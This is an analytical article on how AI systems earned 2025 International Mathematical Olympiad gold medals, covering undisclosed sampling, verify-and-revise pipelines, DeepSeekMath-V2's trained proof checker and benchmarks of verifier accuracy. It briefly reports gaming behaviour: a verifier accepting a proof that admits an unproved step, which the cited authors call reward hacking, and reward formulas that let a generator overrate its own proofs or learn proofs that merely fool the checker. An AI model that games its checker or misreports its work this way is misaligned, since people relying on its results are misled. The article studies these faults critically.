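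Neither company has said how many attempts its system made at each problem, how those attempts were selected or combined, or how much computation the contest took. The critic Gary Marcus asked OpenAI for details including the cost per problem, but the company kept them all private, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

Later interviews add only a little information. Yi Tay, one of four leaders of Google's effort, discusses it in Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*. According to the episode notes, the team trained the contest checkpoint in about a week. The notes also describe repeated sampling, majority votes and language-model judges as related ways to improve on a single attempt. All of these are plausible parts of parallel thinking, but the notes present them as general techniques,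 not as a description of the gold-medal system.

### Tao's objection about testing conditions

In July 2025, Terence Tao argued that a score means little unless the testing conditions are known. He imagined a team leader changing the olympiad's rules while the students still wrote every solution. A team that couldn't count on bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of the changed ones. Tao also said he would not comment on self-reported AI results if the developers had not disclosed their methods beforehand.

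His list of changes can be compared with what the companies have said.

| Change to the rules | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Students get days for each problem, or a machine that fits months of work into the session | Normal sessions, unknown amount of parallel work | Normal sessions, unknown amount of parallel work |
| The leader rewrites the questions in an easier format | No | No |
| Students may use software, textbooks or the internet | No software, but a curated set of solutions | No |
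| The six students work together | In effect, yes | In effect, probably yes |
| The leader suggests approaches | General hints about IMO problems | None specific to the IMO, according to the company |
| The leader submits only the best of several solutions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| A team that does badly withdraws without anyone knowing | Not disclosed | Possible, as OpenAI announced its entry afterwards |

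Tao's objection is strongest on time, teamwork and selection. A student has four and a half hours to think per session, while a system running many copies of a model might do thousands of hours of thinking in the same period. An equal score is therefore poor evidence that a single attempt by the model would be as good as a gold medallist's.

Still, most students would score close to zero even with all of these advantages. Selection and refinement only help if some attempts contain good ideas, so the 2025 models must have been able to produce the ideas in these proofs at least some of the time, which earlier language models mostly could not. How often they did so is unknown, and it could be one attempt in two or one in a thousand.

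### Five moderate problems and one brutal one

The 2025 exam was also an unusually poor test of the limits of the models' ability. On Evan Chen's MOHS difficulty scale, Problems 1 to 5 rate 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and Problem 6 rates 50. Epoch AI found only one other year since 2000 with five or more problems at 25 or below, and only two other problems rated 50.

So neither model could be tested on a problem rated between 25 and 50, where its limit probably lay. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the USAMO, the American national olympiad, in May 2025. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concludes that the gold medals showed better reliability but no clearly new ability.

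This may be slightly too harsh, because MOHS ratings measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 was the easiest for students, but none of the public models that the testing project MathArena tried solved it. Problem 3, rated the hardest of the five, was unusually easy for its position. Greg Burnham, who studies AI mathematics at Epoch AI, noted that more than 15 percent of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any Problem 3 in the previous ten years.

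### How the models proved Problems 1 and 3

Problem 1 concerns a triangular array of points with n points along each side, where n is at least 3. Each point must lie on at least one of n lines. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the n lines can be sunny, and the answer is 0, 1 or 3.

The outer edge of the array contains 3(n − 1) points. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n is 4 or more, 2n is less than 3(n − 1), so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle with n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny ones. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, which can be checked by hand.

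A person can see from a drawing that removing one side of the array leaves a smaller array of the same shape. Chen's solution covers this reduction in one sentence, while both models needed paragraphs of algebra. Working in coordinates requires relabeling the remaining points and checking that they satisfy the original condition with n − 1 in place of n. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the models' weak spatial intuition, and guesses that they just needed more thinking time to compensate for it. The algebra would be unusual in a human solution, but it follows the same plan.

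Problem 3 is about functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers for which f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. The answer is 4.

The usual approach is to substitute convenient numbers into the rule:

- Setting b equal to a shows that f(n) divides n^n.
- Substituting primes shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. If f(n) = n, the bound of 4n clearly holds, so only the other possibility needs more work.
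- If an odd prime r divided f(n), setting b = r would make r divide r^n − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is a power of 2.
- Since f(3) = 1, f(n) must also divide 3^n − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 3^n − 1 is at most 4n, so f(n) is too.
- A function with f(4) = 16 reaches the bound. One example has f(n) = 1 for odd n and f(n) = 2 for every other even n.

According to Epoch AI, both models followed this route with minor variations. They differed more on Problem 2, a laborious geometry problem. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on a later model, notes that OpenAI's proof is analytic and Google's is more geometric.

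None of these five proofs seems to contain a method new to people. Human gold medallists also use standard techniques, so this doesn't make the proofs worse than a student's. But the 2025 results are therefore evidence of skill in applying what the training data contains, not of going beyond it. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a study that Google commissioned, also found limited creativity in the public version of the model.

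### Why every system failed Problem 6

In Problem 6, Matilda places rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid without overlaps, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The task is to find the smallest number of tiles she needs, which is 2,112. Leaving the gaps along a diagonal is an obvious idea, but it takes 4,048 tiles.

On a 4 × 4 grid, Matilda needs six tiles if she leaves the gaps on a diagonal. She needs only five if she leaves them in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3 of successive rows, because a 2 × 2 tile then fits in the middle with four 1 × 2 tiles around it. The full solution repeats this pattern with 45 × 45 blocks, which fit because 2025 is 45 squared.

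Proving that no arrangement uses fewer tiles is much harder. Let a be the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked, in order, from a row-by-row list of the gaps' columns, and let b be the length of the longest decreasing one. A theorem by Erdős and Szekeres implies that a times b is at least 2025, so a + b is at least 90. The hard step is showing that the number of tiles is at least 2025 + a + b − 3, and therefore at least 2,112.

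Only six contestants got full marks on this problem, and another 55 got partial credit, according to the blogger Simon Willison. No AI system scored any points. Epoch AI says that the problem requires abstraction, creativity and many steps all at once, and that the right number is hard even to guess. Wei told Sequoia Capital that models are better at problems with many small steps, while combinatorics often requires a leap of insight.

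More computation did not help. According to Hsu, OpenAI used a lot of it on the problem and got back "No answer". *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's gold-medal model made no meaningful progress even when scaled up to an extreme degree. These results would be expected if each attempt had a close to zero chance of success.

Feng and colleagues got a correct solution from a Deep Think version of January 2026. Its first response had the right answer and construction, but cited the difficult inequality as a known theorem that probably doesn't exist. Their experts thought this response deserved 1 to 3 points. The researchers then told the model to rewrite the solution using only elementary techniques, and it produced a full proof. People therefore acted as the critic in this refinement. The problem had also been public for six months,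 and Feng and colleagues do not claim that the model had never seen it.

OpenAI attached more significance to its model's failure. Wei said that the model "knew" it had no correct solution, and he saw this as progress on the tendency of language models to invent convincing but wrong proofs. Epoch AI finds the claim plausible, because language models are decent at judging proofs in this kind of contest. But a system with a separate selector would also return "No answer" if the selector rejected every attempt. One refusal on the hardest problem is also weak evidence of reliability. Better evidence would be how often the system submits a wrong proof and how often it gives up on a problem it could have solved.

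Google has published figures of this kind for Aletheia, a later system that adds a separate verifier and reviser to Deep Think. On 30 olympiad-style problems, it declined to answer one and scored 98.3 percent on the rest. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60 percent, and a little over 82 percent of those answers were right. It was evidently much better at detecting its own failures on olympiad problems than on more advanced mathematics.

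### A check on other problems

The IMO has only six problems, so Google's results on a larger set are useful. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems that require full proofs. Human experts grade each proof from 0 to 7. The advanced half has 18 new problems by IMO medallists, six altered problems from the 2024 IMO and six from the 2025 USAMO.

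The gold-medal Gemini scored 65.7 percent on the advanced half and 61.1 percent on its new problems. On a 42-point olympiad paper, 65.7 percent is about 27.6 points, too few for gold in 2024, 2025 or 2026. The same model scored 83 percent at the real 2025 olympiad, which supports Epoch AI's view that that paper was unusually favourable.

Even 65.7 percent may be slightly too high. While preparing for the olympiad, Google used the benchmark to identify promising systems, and Luong and colleagues report results for 170 internal systems on the advanced half. A system that outscores many others on the same 30 problems has probably been a little lucky. This selection between systems took place before the contest, in addition to any selection the system did during it.

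The model scored 69 percent on the USAMO problems and only slightly worse on the new ones, so it does not seem to have depended on memorised solutions. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2 percent on the USAMO problems but 11.1 percent on the new ones. It lost three of the new problems to failed queries, but full marks on all three would have raised its score only to about 28 percent.

The benchmark also roughly shows how much the gold-medal system gained over ordinary Gemini models. On the advanced half, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.6 percent, the public version of Deep Think scored 37.6 percent, and the gold-medal model scored 65.7 percent. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2025), Google's Logan Kilpatrick described the public version as a faster variation of the gold-medal model. The gold-medal model had both extra training and more thinking time, so its higher score can't be attributed to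 either alone.

Feng and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They ran versions of Deep Think once per problem, without tools, using different amounts of computation. Scores improved substantially as computation increased by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. Google then continued training, and by January 2026 a new version could match earlier scores with about a hundredth of the computation. Feng and colleagues also credit unspecified technical improvements, so training may not explain the whole reduction. But the pattern resembles AlphaProof's, where training also greatly reduced the search needed for a given score.

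Top scores have since come close to the maximum. Google DeepMind (2026) reports up to 90 percent for Deep Think on the advanced half, and Feng and colleagues report 95.1 percent for Aletheia. Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, lists Aletheia at 91.9 percent in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking at 35.7 percent. It does not explain why its figure for Aletheia is lower. Luong and colleagues released the problems in November 2025 and warned that future models might be trained on them. High scores from newer models are therefore weaker evidence than the 61.1 percent that the gold-medal model scored before the problems were published.

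## Public models with and without a checking pipeline

The companies earned their gold medals by combining new training with undisclosed procedures at inference time. With a public model, outsiders can isolate the effect of the procedure by keeping the weights fixed. On the 2025 olympiad problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a third of the points under one procedure and solved five of the six problems under another.

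### Choosing the best of 32 proofs

The lower score comes from MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on newly released contests. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. For each problem, the model wrote 32 proofs and chose one through a knockout tournament of 31 pairwise comparisons, which it judged itself. MathArena repeated this four times per problem and averaged the scores. Two human judges marked each winning proof using MathArena's own marking scheme, without knowing which model wrote it.

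| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total (of 42) | 16.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| Cost per six problems | $54 | $108 | $132 |

GPT-5 scored 38.1 percent, or 16 of 42 points, and Gemini scored 31.6 percent. Bronze required 19 points, so even GPT-5, the best of the three, would have missed a medal. Grok 4 scored 5 points, or 11.9 percent, but Huang and Yang, whose pipeline produced the higher scores, give its MathArena baseline as 9 points, or 21.4 percent. The difference is unexplained. Many of Grok's first responses gave only a final answer, so its score may depend heavily on how the prompt asks for a proof.

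MathArena did not grade single attempts, so its only evidence of how these models do on the olympiad in one attempt is a judge's brief look at some of the unfiltered proofs. The judge found many of them very weak and estimated that scores without the tournament would have been below 10 percent, or about 4 points. If that estimate is right, choosing among 32 attempts at least tripled Gemini's score. The judge also noticed that some losing proofs were more coherent than the winners but had more factual errors, which suggests that the models did not choose proofs on fluency alone.

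### Huang and Yang's pipeline

The pipeline revises proofs as well as choosing among them. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, an earlier version of their paper, set out the steps:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of getting the final answer, and tells the model to present only the partial results it can prove if it can't finish.
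2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now with a verifier's prompt, goes through the proof line by line and writes a bug report. It must not repair anything. It classes each problem as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the claim may be true but the proof does not establish it.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
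5. The model corrects the proof, and the new version goes back to step 3. If the model disagrees with a complaint, the prompt encourages it to reword the passage so that the verifier won't misread it again.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times in a row, and gives up on one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

Huang and Yang run this whole procedure repeatedly until it yields a solution. The model has no web search, code or other tools.

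Huang and Yang first reported results for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and later added Grok 4 and GPT-5. With each model, the pipeline solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6. They give this as 85.7 percent, but five problems out of six is 83.3 percent, or 35 of 42 points. A score of 85.7 percent is 36 points, which would require a point on Problem 6. Gemini's published attempt at that problem gives the wrong answer, 4,048 tiles. It assumes that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in the next.

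### Length, criticism or selection

The jump from 13 points to 35 could come from longer reasoning, from criticism, or from more selection.

Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call. According to Huang and Yang, even a trivial fact can take a few thousand tokens to prove, and the first draft almost always uses up the limit. In a best-of-32 tournament, every attempt has to fit within that limit. The pipeline lets the model keep its draft and resets the limit at each step, so a proof can take far more reasoning than one call permits. The extra reasoning would help even if the bug reports were worthless. Huang and Yang say that one call isn't enough for a typical IMO problem. That seems too strong, since Gemini averaged 5 points out of 7 on Problem 3 in MathArena's test.

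Problem 2 is the best evidence that the pipeline does more than choose among finished attempts. Gemini and GPT-5 each made 128 attempts at it for MathArena, and all of the tournament winners scored zero. Either none of the attempts was a good proof, or the tournament eliminated any that were. The pipeline solved the problem with both models. One of Gemini's proofs puts the figure into coordinates and works through a long series of algebraic identities, which requires careful calculation more than insight. Extra length may therefore explain much of the improvement on this problem. Criticism would help too, because a single algebra error invalidates the proof.

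The pipeline also selects among solutions, through both the five checks and the repeated runs. The amount of selection depends on the number of runs, which Huang and Yang give only as "some number of times". In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate from their own trial that 100 runs cost about $372 per problem, or about $4 per run. MathArena's tournament cost about $18 per Gemini answer. The pipeline would have cost much less than the tournament if it solved a problem on the first run, and about 20 times as much if it needed all 100. Without the number of runs or the tokens used, nobody can divide the 22-point gain between the three causes.

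*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) tests a similar loop on the same six problems with the newer Gemini 3 Pro. It reports scores of 13, 17 and 22 points for three methods, which used 129,000, 1.31 million and 985,000 tokens respectively. The best method used fewer tokens than the second best, but its 5-point lead is less than the value of one problem. All three scores are well below the 35 points that Huang and Yang report with an older model, so the number of runs or the strictness of the grading probably matters a great deal.

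Dang and colleagues come closer to a controlled test with their own pipeline. When a proof stalls, their system writes out the missing steps as separate conjectures, and fresh copies of the model try to prove or disprove each one without seeing the original proof. The system scored 55 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, the 30-problem set described earlier. Dang and colleagues then removed the conjecture stage and let the ordinary loop of solving and checking use up to 2.1 million tokens on every problem, as many as the full system had used on its hardest one. The loop scored 34.3 percent. How a system uses its tokens evidently matters, but this test doesn't separate the effect of criticism from that of selection either, because both versions include criticism and selection.

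### Grading, hints and contamination

MathArena's judges graded the baselines, while Huang and Yang graded their own pipeline's proofs and published them in full. Epoch AI noted in August 2025 that the pipeline's result was neither preregistered nor independently verified. It still found the result plausible, because MathArena's tournament had already suggested that extra computation gets a model much of the way to a gold-medal score.

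The first two versions of the paper also relied on hints. Huang and Yang told the model to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Of the first five problems, these were the two on which Gemini did worst at MathArena. The third version added solutions without hints, which Huang and Yang say took more sampling. They argue that the hints only saved time, because a larger system would try such standard methods anyway. This is reasonable, since if there are eight standard methods, naming the right one gives the model 3 bits of information, the same as a perfect choice among eight attempts. But Huang and Yang don't say how much extra sampling the hint-free proofs needed, which would show how much the hints helped.

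Contamination is a concern mainly for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, about three weeks after the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were released before it. GPT-5's baseline scores of zero on Problem 2 and 1.8 on Problem 3 are some evidence that it had not memorised the solutions. The finding does not depend on GPT-5, because the two older models also solved five problems with the pipeline.

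### Results from independent tests

A better check is MathArena's own run of the pipeline on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition (IMC), a contest for university students. Huang and Yang report scores of 94.5 percent with the pipeline and 57.7 percent without it, so the improvement was not limited to one olympiad paper. MathArena had no stake in the method, which removes most of the worry about hints and lenient grading. However, the comparison does not control for computation, since the pipeline makes many calls for each problem.

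The pipeline did much worse in Google DeepMind's test. Luong and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on IMO-ProofBench and had experts grade the proofs. The score rose from 55.2 to 69.5 percent on the basic half, but only from 17.6 to 24.8 percent on the advanced half, or from 37 to 52 points out of 210. Of the 15 extra points, 13 came from the 12 problems taken or adapted from the 2024 IMO and the 2025 USAMO. On the 18 problems written for the benchmark, the pipeline added 2 points out of a possible 126. These 18 problems may be harder for the model, or the model may have been more familiar with problems from published contests.

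Dang and colleagues quote Google's settings, which allowed up to 100 runs per problem and stopped once a run returned a solution. The pipeline returned solutions to 28 of the 30 advanced problems, and each solution had passed five checks. The pipeline scored only 52 points in total, so at most seven of the 28 proofs can have earned full marks.

Repeated runs give a fallible verifier more chances to accept a wrong proof. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, and one run in 30 ends with the verifier accepting a wrong proof. After 100 runs, the chance of at least one false accept is about 97 percent. On an easier problem, a correct proof will usually turn up first and end the search. The same pipeline can therefore do very well on the five moderate problems of the 2025 olympiad and still return mostly wrong proofs on a harder set.

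Dang and colleagues also ran the pipeline once on each advanced problem. It accepted proofs for 15 problems and accepted no proof for the other 15. An automatic grader gave full marks to 14 of the accepted proofs and found one wrong. The grader was probably too lenient, because Google's experts can have given full marks to no more than seven proofs after up to 100 runs.

In the one wrong proof that the grader caught, the model had proved two partial results and then written, "I have been unable to rigorously prove this final step." When Dang and colleagues ran the verifier on this text another 20 times, it accepted the proof six times. When they deleted the admission, it rejected the proof all 20 times. They attribute this to the verifier checking only whether the partial results are true once a solution says it is partial. They call this a form of reward hacking, in which a system satisfies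 a test without doing the task. I think it is more simply a clash between two sensible instructions. The solver is told to give honest partial results, and the verifier is told to look for errors, which an honest partial result may not contain. A better prompt could probably fix this particular fault.

Dang and colleagues designed their verifier to be strict. On 1,000 proofs graded by experts, it passed 17.2 percent of those marked at 5 or below. Google's automatic grader passed 31.7 percent, even with a reference solution to compare against. The stricter verifier also rejected more of the good proofs, 26.1 percent compared with 6.2 percent for Google's. This trade-off suits a pipeline, because rejecting a good proof adds another round of work, while accepting a bad one ends the search with a wrong answer.

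### Was the ability already there?

Huang and Yang conclude that a pipeline like theirs converts the "latent capabilities" of models into rigorous proofs. In one sense this must be true, because the weights did not change and, in the runs without hints, people supplied only general instructions. The mathematics in those runs therefore came from the model.

"Latent" could also mean that the model would sometimes write a complete proof in a single attempt. This is likely for Problems 3, 4 and 5, where Gemini averaged between 3.3 and 5 points in MathArena's tournament. There is no such evidence for Problem 2, where the model may have been able to do each stretch of algebra and find enough of its own mistakes, but not to put together a complete proof within one call.

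The single-call scores of public models clearly understate what the models can do. Under automatic grading, Dang and colleagues' pipeline raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 23.8 to 85.7 percent on the advanced problems, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.2 to 66.7 percent. A model may also be able to solve problems that it failed to solve in one particular pipeline. Under expert grading, Dang and colleagues' pipeline scored more than twice as high as Huang and Yang's with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at roughly a tenth of the cost.

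However, developers had already trained all of these models with RL after pretraining, so the gains from a pipeline cannot show whether the latent ability came from predicting human text or from the later training.

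## DeepSeekMath-V2 and its trained proof checker

Huang and Yang's verifier was an ordinary model prompted to look for errors. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a verifier specifically to judge proofs, then used it to train a model that writes them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in far more detail than Google DeepMind or OpenAI have given about their gold-medal systems.

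Like Google, DeepSeek wanted to reward more than correct final answers. Many proof problems have no final answer to check. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained only on final answers are also bad at judging proofs and often accept ones with obvious flaws.

### Training the verifier

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, favouring olympiad problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

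The verifier receives a problem, a proof and these criteria, but no reference solution. It lists the proof's faults and then gives a score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

F × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where F is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward has a loophole. A verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the faults it lists are imaginary. DeepSeek therefore had experts score the verifier's reports as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its own score, M, then multiplies the verifier's reward:

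F × (1 − |s′ − s|) × M

The average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. But both averages came from the meta-verifier, whose scores had also been used to train the verifier, so the rise may partly reflect a better fit to the meta-verifier's scoring.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AdvancedMathBench*, for which they trained their own verifier on university-level proofs. The verifier rejected 67.3 percent of invalid proofs when they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, and 72.1 percent when they also rewarded it for sound reasons. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the gain is only a few proofs.

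### Rewarding the generator

The generator is the model that writes proofs. When DeepSeek asked it to write a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. Its reward therefore depends on both tasks:

F × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × M)

In the table, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and M is the meta-verifier's score for the generator's self-assessment. The table shows the reward when the format is right and M is 1.

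| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets the highest reward for a correct proof and a smaller one for admitting a failure. However, if a proof has a 60 percent chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, the generator maximises its expected reward by giving itself a 1. The formula therefore rewards reporting whether a proof is probably right, a much lower standard than a mathematician would want.

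### Keeping the verifier ahead

The generator learns from the scores of the verifier, which was trained on experts' scores. A wrong proof that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as a correct one, so reinforcement learning makes similar proofs more common. As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to spot. If the verifier stopped improving, the generator would increasingly learn to write proofs that only look right.

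DeepSeek therefore alternated between training the verifier and the generator. In each round, it improved the verifier first, then started the generator from the verifier's weights. Training the verifier required labels for the newest and hardest proofs, which took experts longer and longer to mark.

DeepSeek could automate this work because many checks together catch faults that a single check misses, and because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. Suppose one check catches a subtle fault 10 percent of the time. If the checks are independent, at least one of 64 will catch it 99.9 percent of the time. But if each check also has a 2 percent chance of reporting a fault in a correct proof, 64 checks will raise at least one false alarm on 73 percent of correct proofs. The meta-verifier is meant to remove these false alarms.

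The labelling has three steps:

1. The verifier checks each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier examines every report of a fault several times, and the majority decides whether the report stands.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault stands, it gets a 1. DeepSeek discards the unclear cases or sends them to experts.

This process replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no agreement rate.

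Automatic labelling turns extra checking into training data, much as AlphaProof trained on the proofs that its search had found. A flaw that only one check in ten catches can become an example that trains the next verifier to catch it in a single check. Lean confirmed AlphaProof's proofs, but DeepSeek's checks can all miss a flaw. The proof then gets a score of 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept the flaw.

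### Three ways of running the model

Shao and colleagues tested the finished model at three levels of effort.

| Setting | Problems | Work per problem | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 91 at the level of China's high school league | 8 separate proofs | DeepSeek's verifier, majority of 8 checks |
| Self-revision | 31 from the 2024 IMO shortlist | 32 threads of up to 8 drafts | DeepSeek's verifier, majority of 32 checks |
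| Full search | Three contests, including the 2025 IMO | 64 starting proofs with 64 checks each, then up to 16 rounds of revision | DeepSeek's experts |

With one attempt, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects tested.

In the self-revision test, each thread continued until the generator gave its own proof full marks or had written eight drafts. Allowing more drafts substantially raised the average score of the threads' final proofs, which Shao and colleagues call Pass@1 even though a thread can contain eight attempts. They also used the generator's own scores to select the best of the 32 final proofs. The selected proofs scored well above the average, so the generator's self-assessments were useful for choosing among proofs as well as revising them.

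In both tests, the judge was the same kind of verifier that had rewarded the generator during training. The majority rule also makes the judging lenient, because a flaw doesn't count if most of the checks miss it. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* reports that majority voting hardly improves error detection, while rejecting a proof after a single objection works better as the number of checks grows.

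The full search has a stricter rule and stops early only when a proof passes all 64 of its checks. Otherwise, each round takes the 64 highest-scoring proofs and pairs each one with eight reports from its checks, preferring reports that found faults. The model writes a revision for every pair, or 512 per round. The search uses 64 proofs and 4,096 checks before the first revision. If every revision also gets 64 checks, 16 rounds bring the total to about 8,300 proofs and about 530,000 checks for a single problem. The same model does all the writing and checking. Nvidia later used the same design for a much smaller model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*.

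The three settings use different problems and judges, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal how much each level of effort added. In particular, Shao and colleagues report no expert-graded score for single attempts at the 2025 olympiad.

### The contest scores

With the full search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. It solved four problems and part of a fifth at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. It solved eleven of the twelve Putnam problems completely and the last with minor errors.

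The Putnam result shows that the system could find correct arguments for nearly the whole exam and pick them out of a very large pool of drafts, without a proof assistant or a human critic. It doesn't show that the model is a better mathematician than the best contestant. That student had six hours for all twelve problems, while the system could make thousands of attempts at each.

When DeepSeek published its results in November 2025, problems and solutions from all three contests were already online. The company had also collected its training problems from a contest website, and Shao and colleagues do not mention removing the test problems. DeepSeek's own experts did the grading.

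DeepSeekMath-V2 had more modest results on IMO-ProofBench, which includes problems written for the benchmark. DeepSeek's experts gave it 99 percent on the basic half and 61.9 percent on the advanced half, which would be 26 of 42 points on an olympiad paper. Different graders had given Google's gold-medal Deep Think 89 and 65.7 percent.

DeepSeekMath-V2's score depends on who grades its proofs and how the grades are combined. In the tests for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a language model graded each of DeepSeekMath-V2's advanced proofs 64 times. Averaging the grades gave 73.8 percent. Giving a proof zero if any of its 64 grades was zero lowered the score to 57.7 percent. The rule for combining grades alone therefore changed the score by 16 percentage points, far more than the gap between DeepSeekMath-V2 and Deep Think. Nvidia's researchers adopted the stricter rule after seeing that the average was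 well above the human graders' 61.9 percent, so the closeness of the stricter score to the human one doesn't independently support either figure.

### How often learned verifiers are wrong

Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, but learned verifiers still often do. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions that three leading models wrote to recent olympiad problems. They then tested 29 verifiers. Their main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the rates at which a verifier accepts correct work and rejects incorrect work, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero.

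GPT-5 scored highest on whole solutions, with 89.5. Weak verifiers failed by accepting almost everything. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps and 86 percent of the wrong ones. More thinking time raised the step-level score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by a smaller version of that model did not help.

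Newer models are worse at checking proofs in harder mathematics. Kong and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs for problems from undergraduate to doctoral level. GPT-5.5 accepted 27 percent of the invalid proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62 percent. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 on balanced F1 when it also had to explain its verdicts correctly. These error rates are probably higher than on ordinary attempts, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an earlier verifier had contradicted itself.

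Their trained verifier rejected 77 percent of invalid proofs without repeated checks, and 85 percent when a proof had to pass eight checks. If the checks were independent, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have passed all eight, but 15 percent did. The checks must mostly miss the same errors, so DeepSeek's 64 checks probably catch far fewer invalid proofs than 64 independent checks would.

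Neither benchmark includes DeepSeekMath-V2. Shao and colleagues say that its proofs for the contest problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and that it typically found the real faults in its other proofs. But it failed to fully solve only four problems across the three contests. Even if it rejected its proofs for all four, a verifier that accepts half of all flawed proofs would also reject all four about 6 percent of the time.

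Partial credit is harder to judge than correctness. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO and compared grades on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two experts agreed at 0.76, though they gave exactly the same mark only 58 percent of the time. No model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts' grades, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those two aids, which DeepSeek's verifier also lacks, the best model reached 0.53.

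Some apparent mistakes by verifiers are mistakes in the human labels. *Pessimistic Verification* describes a review of 20 proofs that experts had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained critical errors that the experts had missed, nine had minor faults, and GPT-5 was plainly wrong about only two. This suggests that the benchmarks understate the accuracy of the strongest verifiers, although the method's own developers did the reviewing.

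### Whether checking is easier than proving

DeepSeek's method depends on proofs being easier to check than to write. Pandit and colleagues found some support for this when they had three models grade their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps that a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is a low bar, though, because a model that approved every step would get equal shares. A higher share of correct grades shows only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

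Kong and colleagues compared models' ability to write and check proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proof writing and overall verification scores was only 0.21, partly because GPT-5.5, the best prover, also rejected many valid proofs over trivial omissions. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs but often missed such errors in other models' proofs.

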